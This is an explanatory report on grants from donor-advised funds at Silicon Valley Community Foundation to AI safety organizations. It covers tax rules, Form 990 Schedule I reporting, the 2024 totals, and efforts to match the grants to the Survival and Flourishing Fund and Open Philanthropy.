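# Grants to AI safety organizations through donor-advised funds at Silicon Valley Community Foundation

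## How a donor's money passes through the foundation to a charity

Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) is a public charity in Mountain View, California, that holds and distributes charitable money, mainly through donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives up ownership of the money, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends grants from the account. SVCF holds thousands of these accounts. Most of the grants go to common causes such as universities, hospitals and food banks, but for some years some have also gone to organizations that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Several of those organizations regard AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. SVCF reports the grants as its own in its public tax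 return, without naming the donors.

### The foundation

Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) was created when two older charities merged, the Peninsula Community Foundation in San Mateo and Community Foundation Silicon Valley in San Jose. SVCF's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2015), which covers 2013, lists 2006 as its year of formation. It opened in January 2007. A community foundation traditionally collects gifts from the residents of one area and spends them there. SVCF still does some of that, but its size comes from gifts of technology shares. In December 2012 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan announced a gift of 18 million Facebook shares, then worth about $500 million. A year later Zuckerberg announced a gift of another 18 million shares, then worth $990 million.

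SVCF had $12.3 billion in assets at the end of 2024 and reported $3.3 billion in grants for the year, according to Siviq, a website that republishes data from nonprofit tax returns. Donors gave it $2.03 billion in publicly traded securities that year in 203 contributions, an average of about $10 million each.

A few large donors can greatly change the yearly totals. *Where tech, politics & giving meet*, a 2024 Associated Press interview with SVCF chief executive Nicole Taylor, reports that SVCF's donors gave out $2.6 billion in 2022 and nearly $4.6 billion in 2023. Taylor attributed the increase to some large donors. Nearly half of the 2024 total, $1.59 billion, went to National Philanthropic Trust, which also runs donor-advised funds. Presumably most of that money moved from accounts at one charity to accounts at another and had not yet reached anyone who would spend it.

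### The organizations that receive the money

The seven most important AI safety groups among SVCF's recipients do rather different things. The oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, was founded in 2000. It spent most of its history on mathematical research into controlling smarter-than-human AI and now mainly campaigns for an international halt to building it. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, studies how AI models fail and runs events and office space for others in the field. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does technical research and public advocacy. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI scientists, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

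The other four mainly support people outside their own staff. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps university research groups with hiring, purchasing and other tasks that universities do slowly. MATS trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with established mentors for a few months. Constellation runs a shared research center in Berkeley, with fellowships and programs for visitors. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative offers courses and fellowships to students and early-career researchers around Harvard and MIT.

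### From gift to grant

Suppose someone owns shares in a technology company and wants to support an AI safety organization eventually, but has not decided which one. *A Guide to Donor Advised Funds*, a Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) brochure for prospective donors from about 2021, describes how they can give through a fund. The donor opens an account with at least $5,000. SVCF accepts cash, listed stock, shares in private companies (including pre-IPO stock), and cryptocurrency, and the gift is irrevocable.

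Donors get the tax benefit immediately, even if no charity receives any money for years. According to the guide, they can deduct up to 60 percent of their adjusted gross income for cash and 30 percent for stock held longer than a year, and carry any excess forward for up to five tax years. Donors who give privately held assets directly can often deduct the full market value and avoid capital gains tax on the increase. SVCF explicitly markets the accounts to people facing a "wealth event" such as an initial public offering, when they have a large tax bill and may not yet have any giving plans.

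In exchange the donor loses the money for good. To claim the deduction, a donor needs a letter from the charity stating that it has "exclusive legal control over the contributed assets", as the Council on Foundations' *Substantiating Contributions to Donor-Advised Funds* explains. Congress wrote the same idea into the definition it adopted in 2006, now in the U.S. Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023). An account counts as a donor-advised fund if:

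- the charity identifies it separately by whose contributions it holds;
- a sponsoring organization (the public charity that maintains the account, here SVCF) owns and controls it;
- the donor, or someone the donor appoints, has or reasonably expects to have a say over grants or investments because of having given the money.

SVCF invests the money until it is granted to a charity. The donor can choose among five investment pools, which run from money-market securities to a mix of global stocks, bonds and alternatives. With $1 million or more, the donor can recommend an outside investment adviser to manage the account.

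After choosing a charity, such as MATS, the donor submits a recommendation through SVCF's website or by email. SVCF checks that the charity is eligible, which usually takes a few days, and then sends a check or an electronic transfer. The payment comes with a letter stating the purpose of the grant and the name of the fund it came from, unless the donor prefers anonymity. The charity may well know more than the public about the source of the grant, but it may know only the fund's name, which donors can choose freely.

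SVCF's eligibility check is based on tax law. The U.S. Code imposes a 20 percent tax on the sponsoring organization, here SVCF, for any grant from a donor-advised fund to an individual. The tax also applies to grants to most organizations that aren't public charities, unless the purpose is charitable and the sponsoring organization takes formal responsibility for how the recipient spends the money. A donor whose advice produces more than an incidental benefit for the donor or a related person can owe 125 percent of that benefit. The rule on individuals affects AI safety because much of the field's work starts with a lone researcher or a project that isn't yet a legal entity. Donors can't pay these people directly from an SVCF account. The money has to go through an established charity, often a fiscal sponsor, which receives and administers money for a project without its own charitable status.

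Legally, SVCF makes the grant. The IRS (the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency) has given the example of a donor who contributes $1,000,000, deducts all of it that year and advises on grants in later years. This is legitimate only if the sponsoring charity, in this case SVCF, has the right to disregard the advice. In practice, sponsors usually do what the donor asks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's 2016 article *Foundation Posts Donor Advised Fund Data to Quell Criticism*. A grant from SVCF to MIRI therefore most likely reflects a donor's view on superintelligence, and SVCF's board probably has no view on the subject.

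A grant from SVCF most likely began with a donor's recommendation, but not all of SVCF's grants do. Of the $823 million that SVCF granted in 2015, The Chronicle of Philanthropy found only $479.7 million in a catalog that covered both the donor-advised funds and SVCF's own discretionary programs. SVCF had left out grants made through employee matching funds and grants made by its supporting organizations, which are separate charities attached to it that resemble private foundations. A grant of several million dollars to a small AI research group doesn't look like employee matching, but SVCF's name on a grant does not by itself prove that the money came from a donor-advised fund.

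### How a private foundation differs

The main alternative for a rich donor is a private foundation, a charity typically funded by one family or company. It also makes grants in its own name, but that name is usually easy to trace to the donor, whereas a grant from SVCF could have come from any of its many donors. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2025), a private foundation must also attach to its annual IRS return the names and addresses of new "substantial contributors", meaning people or bodies whose total gifts are more than $5,000 and more than 2 percent of everything the foundation has ever received.

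A private foundation gives donors more control than a donor-advised fund but has lower limits on tax deductions. In SVCF's comparison, the limits for a private foundation are 30 percent of income for cash and 20 percent for listed stock, compared with 60 and 30 percent for a donor-advised fund.

Donor-advised funds have no legal minimum for annual payouts, but private foundations do. The U.S. Code bases a foundation's minimum on 5 percent of the value of its assets, excluding those it uses directly for its charitable work. A foundation that falls short owes a 30 percent tax on the undistributed amount, and a further 100 percent if it doesn't make up the gap within 90 days of notice, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*.

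Taylor disagrees with the critics. She told the Associated Press that private foundations are the ones that sit on their assets, whereas the largest donor-advised funds at SVCF are its most active and pay out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The 2024 figures partly support her. SVCF's grants that year came to about 32 percent of the assets it held at the start of the year, or about 17 percent without the transfer to National Philanthropic Trust, which is still more than three times the private foundation minimum. But these are averages across the whole institution, so they don't show how many accounts are dormant. SVCF has a mild safeguard against dormancy. If a fund makes no grants for two years, SVCF moves the money into its community fund. As Taylor described the policy, one small grant would seem to be enough to keep an account open.

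Donors have no deadline for recommending grants, so a grant recommended in 2023 may come from stock donated in 2013. Matching large gifts to SVCF with large grants from it in the same year is therefore weak evidence of who funded a grant.

### Reading a line of Schedule I

The public record of this process is Form 990, the annual return that most US tax-exempt organizations file with the IRS and must make public. Filers list grants to organizations in the United States on the form's Schedule I. The IRS introduced the schedule for tax year 2008 in place of attachments with no fixed layout, as it explained in *Schedule I, Grants and Other Assistance to Organizations, Governments and Individuals* (2007). SVCF has therefore reported these grants in the same format for nearly all of its history.

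On each line, the filer enters a recipient's full legal name and address, its tax number, the section of the tax code that exempts it, the amount of cash, the value of any noncash assistance, and the purpose, as required by the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024). For example, SVCF's entry for Constellation Research Center Inc, of Berkeley, for 2024 lists it as a 501(c)(3) organization (the ordinary status for a charity), with $10,000,000 for "Sciences".

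SVCF mostly fills the purpose column with broad labels, although the IRS tells filers to avoid general terms such as "scientific" and write something more specific. It lists FAR AI, MATS and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative under "Sciences", along with a natural history museum in Santa Cruz. It lists the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley group that runs workshops on reasoning, under "Health". Finding the AI safety grants therefore requires knowing the recipients' names in advance. Addresses can mislead too (FAR AI's is in San Diego, though it works from Berkeley), so the tax number is the safest way to follow a group from year to year.

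The amount is the recipient's total for the year, and a recipient gets a line only if that total exceeds $5,000. If one donor recommends $4,000 for a group and another recommends $2,000, SVCF reports a single line of $6,000, which a reader can't tell from one donor's grant. Lines in the millions are also ambiguous. A round figure like Constellation's looks like one person's decision, and an uneven one like the $4,042,029 for MATS looks like several grants added together, but both are guesses. Some other filers spread one recipient over several lines. *Why are some grants listed separately on the IRS 990 Grantee Schedule?*, a help page from the grant software maker NPact, attributes this to the column heading, which calls for a purpose for each grant. Anyone adding up a group's money needs to check for repeat entries.

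Timing can also distort the reported amounts. A charity that uses accrual accounting generally records a multi-year grant in the year it promises the money, at the grant's present value. SVCF ended 2024 with $1.73 billion in grants promised but not yet paid, so a large reported grant may cover several years of support, and the recipient may receive much of the cash later.

The IRS requires SVCF to report grants to organizations abroad in Schedule F of its return, not Schedule I. Schedule F also includes grants to American charities that are meant for a designated foreign one. SVCF reported $160 million in foreign grants for 2024. If a donor used an SVCF account to support an AI safety group in Britain, for example, the grant would not appear in Schedule I.

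## What the tax returns show, year by year

In 2024 SVCF granted about $26.3 million to 16 organizations that work mainly on AI safety or risk from advanced AI. This was about 0.8 percent of the $3.16 billion it granted to organizations in the United States that year. Constellation, FAR AI and MATS received more than three quarters of the $26.3 million. The figures for earlier years cover only a few recipients, so they show how SVCF's grants to those groups changed but not how much it gave to the whole field.

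### The grants in 2024

The amounts below come from Siviq's copy of SVCF's 2024 return. This narrow count includes only organizations whose main work is AI safety or risk from advanced AI. Each grant counts in full, even if the recipient also does other work. The count omits line items of $7,500 or less, which would hardly change the total.

| Recipient | Main work | SVCF's purpose label | Amount |
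|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | Shared research center | Sciences | $10,000,000 |
| FAR AI | Research, events and office space | Sciences | $6,015,000 |
| MATS | Training of new researchers | Sciences | $4,042,029 |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | Courses and fellowships | Sciences | $1,849,420 |
| BERI | Support for university research groups | Public Safety | $1,514,060 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and advocacy | Sciences | $1,050,540 |
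| Epoch AI | Data and research on AI progress | Sciences | $600,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | The online forum LessWrong and a conference venue | Education | $590,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | Research on AI scenarios and policy | Education | $320,000 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behavior | Sciences | $80,000 |
| Alignment Research Center | Theoretical research on controlling AI | Sciences | $50,450 |
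| MIRI | Campaign for a halt to smarter-than-human AI | Sciences | $50,000 |
| The Future Society | AI governance | International Development | $50,000 |
| Sage Future | Public demonstrations of AI and forecasting tools | Education | $27,000 |
| METR | Tests of what AI models can do by themselves | Sciences | $20,000 |
| AI Safety at UCLA | Student group | Education | $12,700 |
| **Total** | | | **$26,271,199** |

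The largest of these grants is big but not exceptional by SVCF's standards. Only 21 recipients received more than Constellation, but one of them, a cancer research institute, received $40 million, more than all 16 AI safety groups together. AI safety's share of the $3.16 billion total was 0.8 percent, but half of that total was the transfer to National Philanthropic Trust. Without that transfer, the share is about 1.7 percent, which better reflects AI safety's place among grants to working charities.

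Small grants in the returns are a poor guide to the size of the recipients. METR, one of the best-known evaluators of AI models, is listed as receiving only $20,000, presumably because its main funders don't use SVCF.

### How far the total depends on the counting rule

It is debatable whether three of the 16 organizations count as AI safety groups. BERI has also worked with groups that study other existential risks, Epoch AI mostly measures AI progress, and LessWrong covers many subjects besides AI. Without these three, the total falls to $23.6 million.

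The narrow count does not include every organization that works on AI. It leaves out the Allen Institute for AI ($1,475,000), which builds openly available models; OpenMined ($1,200,000), which makes privacy software; the Collective Intelligence Project ($900,000), which works on public input into technology; and the Partnership on AI ($375,000), a forum for companies and civil society groups. Counting these grants as AI safety would bring the total to $30.2 million.

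The wide count adds organizations that spend only part of their money on AI safety or existential risk. They fall into several groups, such as regranters (charities that pass donations on to other charities), and the case for counting them is much stronger for some than for others.

| Added in the wide count | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy USA | Advises large donors and regrants money, partly for work on AI | $6,785,866 |
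| Council on Strategic Risks | Works on nuclear and biological weapons, but also on climate and security | $6,671,222 |
| Rethink Priorities | Studies AI alongside animal welfare and global health | $5,118,886 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Runs reasoning workshops and has long had close ties to AI safety researchers | $2,290,000 |
| Convergent Research | Starts research teams in many sciences, a few of them relevant to AI safety | $1,850,000 |
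| Ashgro | Acts as fiscal sponsor, mainly for AI safety projects | $1,176,285 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasts AI progress and catastrophic risks, among other things | $1,171,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Makes grants for AI safety and for many other causes | $1,000,000 |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | Works on preventing severe pandemics | $915,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | Studies how powerful institutions make decisions, including about AI | $610,000 |
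| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | Has housed a range of charitable projects and made grants for AI safety research | $422,311 |
| Six smaller recipients | Work partly on AI or other catastrophic risks, or regrant money for such work | $320,000 |
| **Total added** | | **$28,330,570** |

The six smaller recipients are Manifold for Charity, Founders Pledge, SecureBio, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the ALLFED Institute and the Foresight Institute.

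Ashgro could easily belong in the narrow count. Convergent Research probably has the weakest case for inclusion. The decision to include the Council on Strategic Risks matters most, because it accounts for nearly a quarter of the added money and many people would describe its work as ordinary national security. It is included because a count that covers pandemic prevention can't consistently leave out biological weapons.

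Giving What We Can USA ($2,200,000) and the RAND Corporation ($2,000,000) stay out. The former encourages people to give to charity and the latter is a very large policy institute, and in both cases AI safety seems too small a part of the whole. The rule still involves judgment, so the range is more informative than any one total:

| Counting rule for 2024 | Total | Share of SVCF's domestic grants |
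|---|---|---|
| Narrow, without BERI, Epoch AI and Lightcone | $23.6 million | 0.7% |
| Narrow | $26.3 million | 0.8% |
| Narrow, plus the four other AI organizations | $30.2 million | 1.0% |
| Wide, without the Council on Strategic Risks | $47.9 million | 1.5% |
| Wide | $54.6 million | 1.7% |
| Wide, plus Giving What We Can and RAND | $58.8 million | 1.9% |

The narrow total is fairly stable. The wide total is about twice as large and much less certain, and it overstates what these recipients spent on AI safety because it counts each grant in full. For example, a $5.1 million grant to Rethink Priorities might have been entirely for research on farmed animals.

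The true figure could also be higher, because neither count includes grants to universities. SVCF granted $7.8 million to the University of California, Berkeley, and its foundation in 2024, all of it for "Education". A grant meant for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group, would look like any other gift to the university.

### What the purpose labels hide

Ten of the 16 organizations in the narrow count, with 90 percent of the money, are under "Sciences". But so are the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial life, and the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. BERI and Doctors Without Borders are both under "Public Safety". The organizations in the wide count are under eight different labels.

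SVCF appears to label the recipient rather than each grant. It labeled its grants to BERI "Public Safety" every year from 2020 to 2024, although BERI's projects changed. Some other funders give much more detail in their returns. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a funding profile based on tax returns, includes a 2021 grant from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. The grant's purpose entry lists research centers at Cambridge and Oxford, a program for machine learning engineers, and two researchers working on AI governance. National Philanthropic Trust used labels as broad as SVCF's for its grants to BERI, with "Human Services" in 2022 and 2023 and "Education" in 2024.

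Searching by name is also difficult because METR appears under its full name, Model Evaluation and Threat Research, and Epoch AI appears as Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc. BERI, METR and the Alignment Research Center all have addresses in Covina, a suburb of Los Angeles, as do an animal charity and a children's camp, presumably because an accounting or payment service there handles their mail.

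### Earlier years

Only BERI has an amount for every year from 2020. In the table below, a dash means there is no established figure, not that SVCF gave nothing.

| Recipient | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERI | – | $750,200 | $703,000 | $5,165,300 | $4,807,310 | $1,514,060 |
| Center for AI Safety | – | – | – | – | $1,455,200 | $1,050,540 |
| MIRI | $2,762,500 | – | – | – | – | $50,000 |
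| Ought | $1,250,000 | – | – | – | – | – |

BERI received $12,939,870 over the five years, more than three quarters of it in 2022 and 2023. Its grants rose more than sevenfold between 2021 and 2022. Siviq and Grantable both give 2024 amounts for BERI and the Center for AI Safety, and the amounts match to the dollar. This makes copying errors less likely, but it doesn't independently confirm what SVCF reported, since both sites use the same filings.

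The 2019 figures include only the grants above about $1.2 million on that year's return, so they don't add up to a total for the year. They show that SVCF was involved in AI safety before the field grew rapidly in the 2020s. MIRI's $2.8 million put it among SVCF's 100 largest recipients. Ought, which received $1.25 million, was a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people reason about difficult questions. MIRI's grant was much smaller in 2024, but two years of data can't show whether the drop was sudden or gradual.

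In 2019, SVCF granted $30,000,000 to OpenAI Inc, also for "Sciences", according to Siviq's copy of the return. OpenAI Inc is the nonprofit at the head of the company that later released ChatGPT. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit laboratory with the stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so a donor in 2019 could reasonably have considered this a grant for AI safety. The narrow rule excludes it because OpenAI's main work was building AI. This exclusion affects the totals more than all the borderline cases in the 2024 narrow count. The grant was larger than SVCF's 2024 grants to all 16 AI safety groups combined.

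The most recent SVCF return listed on Siviq is for 2024. A charity that reports by calendar year can extend the deadline for its 2025 return to mid-November 2026, and data sites usually add returns some time after that.

### BERI, MATS and the risk of counting money twice

BERI's grants from SVCF fell from $4.8 million to $1.5 million in 2024. This is more likely because MATS, one of the programs BERI supported, had begun to receive money under its own name than because donors had lost interest in BERI.

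Other funders' purpose entries show that BERI handled money for MATS. Founders Pledge mentioned "MATS London" in a 2023 grant to BERI. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave BERI $237,000 for the "ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program", MATS's full name. SVCF's label doesn't show how much of its money to BERI was for MATS. But in 2024 SVCF gave the two organizations $5,556,089 together, more than it gave BERI alone in either of the previous two years. This may mean that support for the work continued at about the same level and that the main change was which legal entity received it.

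Some of the money may also have gone through National Philanthropic Trust instead. The trust's grants to BERI rose from $653,995 in 2023 to $1,113,000 in 2024, the year SVCF made its large transfer to the trust. That increase is far too small to explain the whole fall, and it could have come from unrelated donors.

BERI's 2024 return shows $1,521,400 in grants to MATS. When a donor gives money to BERI and BERI passes it to MATS, both organizations report it as income. An estimate of the whole field's income that adds the two together could therefore count up to $1.5 million twice.

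BERI passed on almost the same amount as the $1,514,060 it received from SVCF, but it may not have been the same money. BERI received another $2.9 million in recorded grants that year, and it could also have used money from earlier years. The reporting periods may also differ, because a 2024 Form 990 covers a fiscal year that can begin at any time in 2024.

None of this affects the narrow count, which adds up only what SVCF paid out. SVCF's grants to BERI and MATS are separate payments, so adding them together doesn't count any money twice. Double counting could occur if someone combines SVCF's grants with those of the regranters in the wide count. For example, Manifold for Charity received $120,000 from SVCF in 2024 and gave the Center for AI Safety $190,000 that same year, some of which could have come from SVCF.

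### SVCF beside other funders

SVCF was BERI's largest recorded funder by a wide margin. Of the $19.6 million in grants to BERI that Grantable found in tax returns for 2020 to 2024, SVCF supplied 66 percent. Its share varied greatly from year to year:

| Year | SVCF's grants to BERI | All recorded grants to BERI | SVCF's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $750,200 | $777,723 | 96% |
| 2021 | $703,000 | $2,339,578 | 30% |
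| 2022 | $5,165,300 | $5,695,800 | 91% |
| 2023 | $4,807,310 | $6,372,868 | 75% |
| 2024 | $1,514,060 | $4,456,521 | 34% |

The share was low in 2021 mostly because Founders Pledge gave $1.6 million. By 2024 BERI had a more even mix of funders, with over $1 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $762,650 from Vanguard Charitable, another sponsor of donor-advised funds. These two and SVCF supplied 80 percent of BERI's recorded grants over the five years, so the tax returns list an intermediary for most of this money, not the person who chose BERI.

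The Center for AI Safety depended much less on SVCF. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants for 2023 and 2024, of which $9.2 million came from Good Ventures and $2.5 million, or 19 percent, from SVCF. All of the recorded Good Ventures money came in 2023, so SVCF became the largest recorded funder in 2024. SVCF's share rose from 14 to 46 percent that year, even though its grant shrank by more than a quarter.

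These percentages are shares of recorded grants, not total income. They leave out gifts from individuals who give directly to BERI or the Center for AI Safety and from foreign donors with no US charity, because neither files a Form 990. Late filings can also add grants for 2024. SVCF's share of either group's income is therefore probably lower than these figures, perhaps by a lot.

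## What donors and recipients say about the source of the money

Anyone tracing SVCF's AI safety grants to a donor has to rely on what donors, their advisers and the recipients have published. Two advisers, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), have said publicly that they use SVCF accounts. Open Philanthropy's published grants fit several of SVCF's largest AI safety amounts. SFF's published grants fit much less well, even though its SVCF account is better documented.

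The evidence for any one grant falls into one of three grades:

- **Stated:** a donor or adviser says that it uses an SVCF account.
- **Matched:** a published grant agrees with a line in SVCF's Schedule I in recipient, year and amount.
- **Unknown:** no known publication links the line to anyone.

A donor's or recipient's statement shows that an account at SVCF exists, but usually not which grants came from it. A particular grant can sometimes be traced by matching a published grant to one SVCF made, though the match could be a coincidence. The evidence is strongest when an adviser known to use SVCF has published a grant that exactly matches one of SVCF's.

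### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's account

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It evaluates applications and recommends grants, and donors decide whether to fund them. Its main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. Impala, a website that republishes nonprofit tax data, lists $2.5 million in grants from BERI to SVCF, which presumably includes this starting money. BERI has also received grants from SVCF.

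Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its evaluation method, the S-Process. A changing group of independent assessors makes the recommendations, guided by the donors' stated priorities but free to support applications outside them. Some recommendations are matching pledges, which SFF's donors pay only if the applicant raises money elsewhere, so a recipient may never receive the full amount announced.

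SFF says it has a donor-advised fund at SVCF under its own name and occasionally uses others. It processes some grants through a separate body, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which also builds the software for the S-Process.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes a list of its recommendations, naming the source and recipient of each grant. Until the end of 2020, it listed "SFF DAF" as the source of some grants. These total $2,882,000, and LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality were among the main recipients. None went to BERI, and FAR AI did not yet exist. These grants have the strongest public evidence available because the adviser has named both the account and the recipient.

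But they explain little of SVCF's largest AI safety grants. In 2019, SFF's account gave at most $100,000 of the $1,250,000 that SVCF reported for Ought. Its contribution to MIRI's $2,762,500 was at most $70,000, for AI Impacts, a research project that MIRI housed.

In later rounds, SFF names the donor rather than the account. The donor is usually Tallinn, but SFF has also named the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Future of Life Institute, among others. In 2026 it added Dustin Moskovitz, and it expects its donors to give $63.64 million in that year's main round, far above its estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz sometimes gives much more than Tallinn to the same organization. FAR AI, for example, is to receive $771,000 from Moskovitz and $7,000 from Tallinn, plus a matching pledge of up to $97,000.

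### Comparing SFF's grants with SVCF's

If SFF's account at SVCF also paid for the later grants, SVCF's returns should list them. The table below compares SFF's grants with SVCF's for BERI, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, including projects funded through BERI or FAR AI. The fourth column shows what remains of SVCF's amount if SVCF paid every SFF grant. The last column accounts for Founders Pledge, another charity that appears to have paid many of SFF's grants.

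| Recipient and year | SVCF's grants | SFF's published grants | Unexplained if SVCF paid them all | Unexplained if Founders Pledge paid its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERI, 2022 | $5,165,300 | $328,000 | $4,837,300 | $5,155,300 |
| BERI, 2023 | $4,807,310 | $1,960,000 | $2,847,310 | $3,728,310 |
| FAR AI, 2022 | $625,000 | $524,000 | $101,000 | $625,000 |
| FAR AI, 2023 | $4,187,013 | $3,555,000 | $632,013 | $1,779,013 |
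| FAR AI, 2024 | $6,015,000 | $963,000 | $5,052,000 | $5,419,304 |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | $1,455,200 | $931,000 | $524,200 | $524,200 |

Even under the assumption most favorable to SFF, 63 percent of SVCF's $22.3 million is unexplained. The figure rises to 77 percent under the more realistic assumption in the last column.

The evidence for Founders Pledge is that several of its grants exactly match sums from SFF's list. Grantable lists a $20,000 grant from Founders Pledge to BERI in 2020, and SFF's list has a single grant of that amount from Tallinn to BERI in the first round of 2020. Grantable's figure for 2021 is $1,596,000, which is the total of Tallinn's six grants to BERI in the next three rounds. Its figure for 2022 is $318,000, the total of two of his three grants to BERI in late 2022. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists $524,000 from Founders Pledge in 2022, exactly what SFF recommended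 for FAR AI. This many exact matches are very unlikely to be coincidental. The amounts for 2023 and 2024 don't match exactly, so the last column is an estimate for those years.

Recipients' announcements don't always name the organization that paid a grant. CHAI (2020), Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced that SFF had donated $247,000 to BERI for BERI's joint work with the center. That grant is one of the six that make up the $1,596,000, so Founders Pledge almost certainly paid it. CHAI credited SFF, which had recommended the grant, as is natural in a thank-you note.

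SFF recommended the $247,000 in the second half of 2020, and BERI seems to have received it in 2021. Similar delays could move some of the amounts in the table to another year, but they wouldn't come close to filling the gaps.

SVCF's smaller grants in 2024 also suggest that most of SFF's money for the recipients went through another channel, although SFF does have an account at SVCF. SFF recommended $586,000 for Palisade Research in its main 2024 round, and SVCF reported only $80,000. For METR the amounts are $204,000 and $20,000, and for the Alignment Research Center $197,000 and $50,450. Some of the recommended money may have arrived in 2025. But SFF had also recommended $370,000 for Palisade in late 2023, and a delay of a few months would have put that grant in SVCF's 2024 return.

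### Two matches that fail

SVCF reported a $1,050,540 grant to the Center for AI Safety for 2024, and SFF lists a $1,000,000 grant from Tallinn to the center that year. By SFF's account, Tallinn's grant was not part of the money SVCF reported, although a few small donors could otherwise account for the $50,540 difference. The grant came from SFF's Initiative Committee, which recommends grants outside the S-Process, and SFF says that it processes the committee's grants through SFC.

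SFF's main 2024 round doesn't fit either, because its $1,146,000 for the center is more than SVCF reported for the whole year. The $909,000 that SFF recommended in late 2023 would fit if it arrived in 2024 and other donors gave the remaining $141,540. But almost any large grant below the total would fit if other donors are assumed to have given the rest.

SVCF and SFF each reported $600,000 for Epoch AI in 2024, but these are two different grants unless SFF changed its plans after making its list. SVCF's grant went to Epoch AI's own legal entity. SFF lists its grant as money from Tallinn, with Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity. It was another Initiative Committee grant.

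### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving investigates charities and recommends grants, mostly for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its guide for grantees, *Public Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, says that it typically makes these recommendations to its donor-advised funds at SVCF and National Philanthropic Trust, to Good Ventures and to other affiliated bodies. More than 99 percent of the grants it has recommended have been made.

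The guide also gives a practical reason why a recipient might prefer money from SVCF. US charities must show the IRS that they have broad public support. Grants from Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds count toward that support, but grants from Good Ventures do not.

In the guide's discussion of the progress reports that SVCF requires for some grants, Coefficient Giving tells grantees that "SVCF only makes grants in this area at our recommendation". This can't be literally true of all AI safety grants, since SFF has its own SVCF account. The statement most likely means that SVCF does not choose such grants itself.

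The LittleSis entry *Open Philanthropy Project and Silicon Valley Community Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship* dates the link to 2017. LittleSis, a database of ties between influential people and organizations, appears to quote Open Philanthropy's description of the "Open Philanthropy Project fund" at SVCF, which drew mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna but had also received money from others. In 2025 Open Philanthropy still said that the couple accounted for most of its grantmaking. A match between an SVCF grant and one of Open Philanthropy's therefore identifies the adviser with some confidence and the donors with slightly less.

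The best match is FAR AI's grant for 2022. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* lists a $625,000 grant in December 2022, and SVCF reported exactly that amount for FAR AI that year. The adviser says it uses an SVCF account. Founders Pledge already accounts for SFF's grant to FAR AI for the same year, so there is no other obvious explanation.

SVCF's much larger grant to FAR AI for 2024, $6,015,000, fits less exactly. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* records $2,160,000 from Open Philanthropy over three years, awarded in April 2024. Good Ventures lists another $1,700,000 over three years for FAR Labs, FAR AI's shared office in Berkeley. SVCF could have recorded both grants in full in 2024 despite the three-year terms, and together they would make up 64 percent of its total for FAR AI. Open Philanthropy was quite likely behind a large part of this money, but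 the amounts don't prove it.

Open Philanthropy also sometimes revises its published amounts, so a grant that matched SVCF's tax return when it was made may no longer match. In 2024 Open Philanthropy announced $2,400,000 for research projects at FAR AI under the mentorship of Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists $680,000 for what appears to be the same grant, updated in September 2025. The $2,160,000 for general support is also a revised figure.

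Open Philanthropy's choice of a grant does not show which organization paid for it. For example, not all of its money for FAR AI went through SVCF. Open Philanthropy recommended $645,750 for an earlier set of research projects, and Good Ventures reported paying exactly that amount in 2024.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to BERI and the Center for AI Safety

The case that Open Philanthropy funded BERI through SVCF rests mainly on ruling out other funders. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* records $2,047,268 from Open Philanthropy in November 2022 for MATS, which BERI was supporting at the time. No grant in SVCF's returns matches that amount, but SVCF is the only funder Grantable lists for BERI in 2022 and 2023 that gave enough to include it. Founders Pledge gave $1.2 million over the two years, and National Philanthropic Trust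 gave less than $900,000. Good Ventures isn't listed as paying BERI anything before 2024.

Open Philanthropy made other grants to BERI at around the same time:

- Open Philanthropy gave $1,008,127 for the second group of MATS researchers.
- Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* records $400,000 for a student program run with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.
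- Open Philanthropy gave $428,942 for the fourth group of MATS researchers.

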